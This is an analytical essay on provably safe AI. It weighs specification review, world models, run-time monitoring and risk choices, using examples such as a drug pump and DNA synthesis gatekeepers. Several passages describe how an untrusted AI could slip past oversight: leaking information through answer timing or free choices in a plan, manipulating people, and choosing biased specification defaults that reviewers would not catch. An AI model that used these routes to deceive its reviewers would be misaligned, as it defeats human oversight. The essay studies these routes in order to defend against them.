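In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed having a machine decide which DNA is safe. People on a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a "gatekeeper" program between the AI and the synthesis machine would block everything else. The rule "make only what is on the list" is easy to formalise and review, so the proposal is a good answer to the charge that provable DNA machines are impossible. But the board must still judge which sequences are harmful, and it has no proof that its list is safe. The proposal would also slow down research, because every new sequence would need approval.

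Omohundro adds that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, since powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. If he is right, proofs are more valuable but no easier to obtain.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people also have to trust the hardware. Dickson thinks that trust would require continuous physical inspection. They disagree mainly about how practical this is.

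Ammann is more optimistic than Dickson about using AI to help with modelling. But she doesn't want to automate it fully, because the AI's mistakes or deception could then enter the world model. She would rather train narrow AI systems to assist human experts, and keep the world models readable. This is more cautious than letting a highly capable untrusted AI draft the world model and having people review it afterwards.

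### Modelling people

Ammann says her approach is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post, who did part of a PhD in program synthesis, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology and how a specification could rule out exploiting it.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every behaviour in the set. For the pump, the set can include a nurse who presses any buttons in any order, because the program can still withhold a dose. But when a chatbot gives advice, any harm depends on how the person reacts. If the set includes every reaction, almost any answer could lead to harm, and no useful chatbot is provably safe. Excluding some reactions requires showing that they won't happen, which psychologists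 can't currently do.

Another commenter proposed a way around the problem, based on Ammann's defence against hidden messages. Ammann would have the AI prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. The commenter suggested assuming that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than some number $N$ of bits, and letting people use the AI only $N$ times. The commenter also listed several difficulties, including that nobody knows a safe value of $N$, which may depend on how quickly the bits arrive, and that the AI could send extra information through the time it takes to answer.

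Most tasks also have more than one acceptable solution. A plan with twenty free yes-or-no choices lets the AI choose 20 bits of its output. Ammann would allow a limited amount of this freedom. Such a limit can protect people who receive an AI's verified answers, but not the people who review its specifications, because they have to read a draft that can easily contain thousands of bits the drafter chose.

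Ammann accepts that her approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and she doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. The first commenter had anticipated such a restriction and asked what share of economically valuable work the approach would still cover. Ammann names power grids, supply chains and research management as suitable fields, but gives no estimate. Her approach may be useful in those fields, but the objection still applies to any specification meant to prevent manipulation.

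Another commenter, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, complained that when advocates discuss feasibility, they talk about closed and well-understood fields, but when they discuss importance, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. This is a fair criticism of the broad claims in *Provably safe systems*. The commenter also thought that anyone who believed they had a guarantee would see no point in monitoring the system during operation. This seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can show that the world model is mistaken.

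### Which specifications people can review

How well people can review a safety specification depends on what they can compare it with:

| Domain | What reviewers can compare the draft with | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The definition of the programming language | Very little |
| Access control | The owner's decision about who may see what | Whether that decision was wise |
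| Machines with known physics | Measurements and established engineering models | Rare conditions, and people nearby |
| Biological harm | Experiments on similar organisms or substances | Effects that nobody has tested |
| Social harm | People's judgements, which often conflict | What counts as harm, and what causes it |

A system may involve more than one of these domains. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can specify safety for a self-driving car as a whole, even if they can't specify what it means for its camera software to recognise objects correctly. "Never hit a pedestrian" is a statement about positions and speeds, but a proof of it still needs an assumption about how often the software overlooks a pedestrian.

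Even a specification for software alone can be hard to review. A critic in the same online debate distinguished proving that a program does what its owner wants from proving that it harms no other system. The program might, for example, trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule that out, the world model would have to describe every system the program could reach.

Some of the checks used for ordinary software still work when the specification includes a world model. *Simulation* can test the model against records of what a real machine did. If the machine did something that the model excludes, the model is wrong. This test is useful for common events but rarely reveals an omission that matters only once in a million hours.

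If the pump's world model assumes that $f$ is at least 0.2, a search for *counterexamples* within that model will not find the patient with failing kidneys. Reviewers should therefore have the machine drop or loosen the assumptions one at a time and search again. Without the assumption about $f$, the machine can show that the amount may pass 60 mg at the ninth dose, and a doctor can then say whether such patients exist.

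*Run-time monitoring* can catch some errors that everybody missed. Suppose the pump can measure how much of the drug is in the body. If $f$ is at least 0.2, the body should contain at most 29.5 mg after the fourth dose. The patient with $f = 0.1$ has 34.4 mg, so a monitor can detect the error five hours before the amount passes 60 mg.

Monitoring can make part of the world model unnecessary. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller must keep the system in states from which a simpler backup controller can recover. For the pump, the backup could stop delivery, and the program would give a dose only if the measured amount plus the dose is at most 60 mg. This keeps the amount within the limit for every value of $f$, so nobody has to know how well the kidneys work. Reviewers still have to check that the sensor is accurate, that 60 mg is the right limit and that stopping is safe.

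Such a design requires a warning sign that the system can measure in time and a safe state to return to. A power grid may have both. If somebody releases a virus or spreads a convincing lie, stopping the machine that made it doesn't undo the harm.

Tests that rely on labelled examples also become weaker. A pharmacist can say that 20 mg within two minutes is unsafe, but for social harm there may be no accepted answer. Dickson's example is a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context. Reviewers who disagree about whether this is misinformation can't use it to test a specification. For scientific models in fields such as epidemiology, Ammann's thesis for ARIA suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Checking for consistency can find contradictions, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

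### Choices that review can't settle

Reviewers can determine how much risk a specification permits, but not how much risk people should accept. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 points is a judgment about acceptable risk, not a mistake like `t % 60 == 0`. Two hospitals could both understand the specification correctly and still disagree about whether to accept that risk.

Even if everyone agrees on a risk limit, they still have to decide how it applies to different people. If 1% of patients face a 5% risk and the rest face none, the average risk is 0.05%. A specification that limits the average to 0.1% permits this, but one that limits each patient's risk to 0.1% doesn't. One death every year and a hundred deaths once a century also have the same average, but many people would consider the single disaster worse. Dalrymple and colleagues mention *societal risk curves*, which set how often events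 of each size may happen, but somebody still has to choose the curve.

Ammann's thesis treats these as open problems. Besides public deliberation, it considers mathematical bargaining methods for combining the preferences of different groups, including when those preferences are only partly known. A bargaining method can make a compromise explicit, but people still have to decide who takes part and how much weight each group gets.

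An untrusted drafter can influence these decisions by supplying default values. A draft must define harm and set a time span, baseline, probability model and level of acceptable risk. If each of these five choices has three defensible options, there are $3^5 = 243$ possible specifications. A dishonest drafter could search for one that permits the plan it prefers, and reviewers who ask only whether each choice is defensible would find no error in it.

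People can limit this influence by making the choices before they see a draft, or by requiring the drafter to leave them blank. They can also run the verifier with several values and see which plans change between acceptable and unacceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications differ, which would help people understand what they are choosing between. But even if the drafter leaves every value blank, its draft determines which values people fill in. If the draft has a single $\varepsilon$ for all patients, the people who fill it in may never consider a stricter limit for children.
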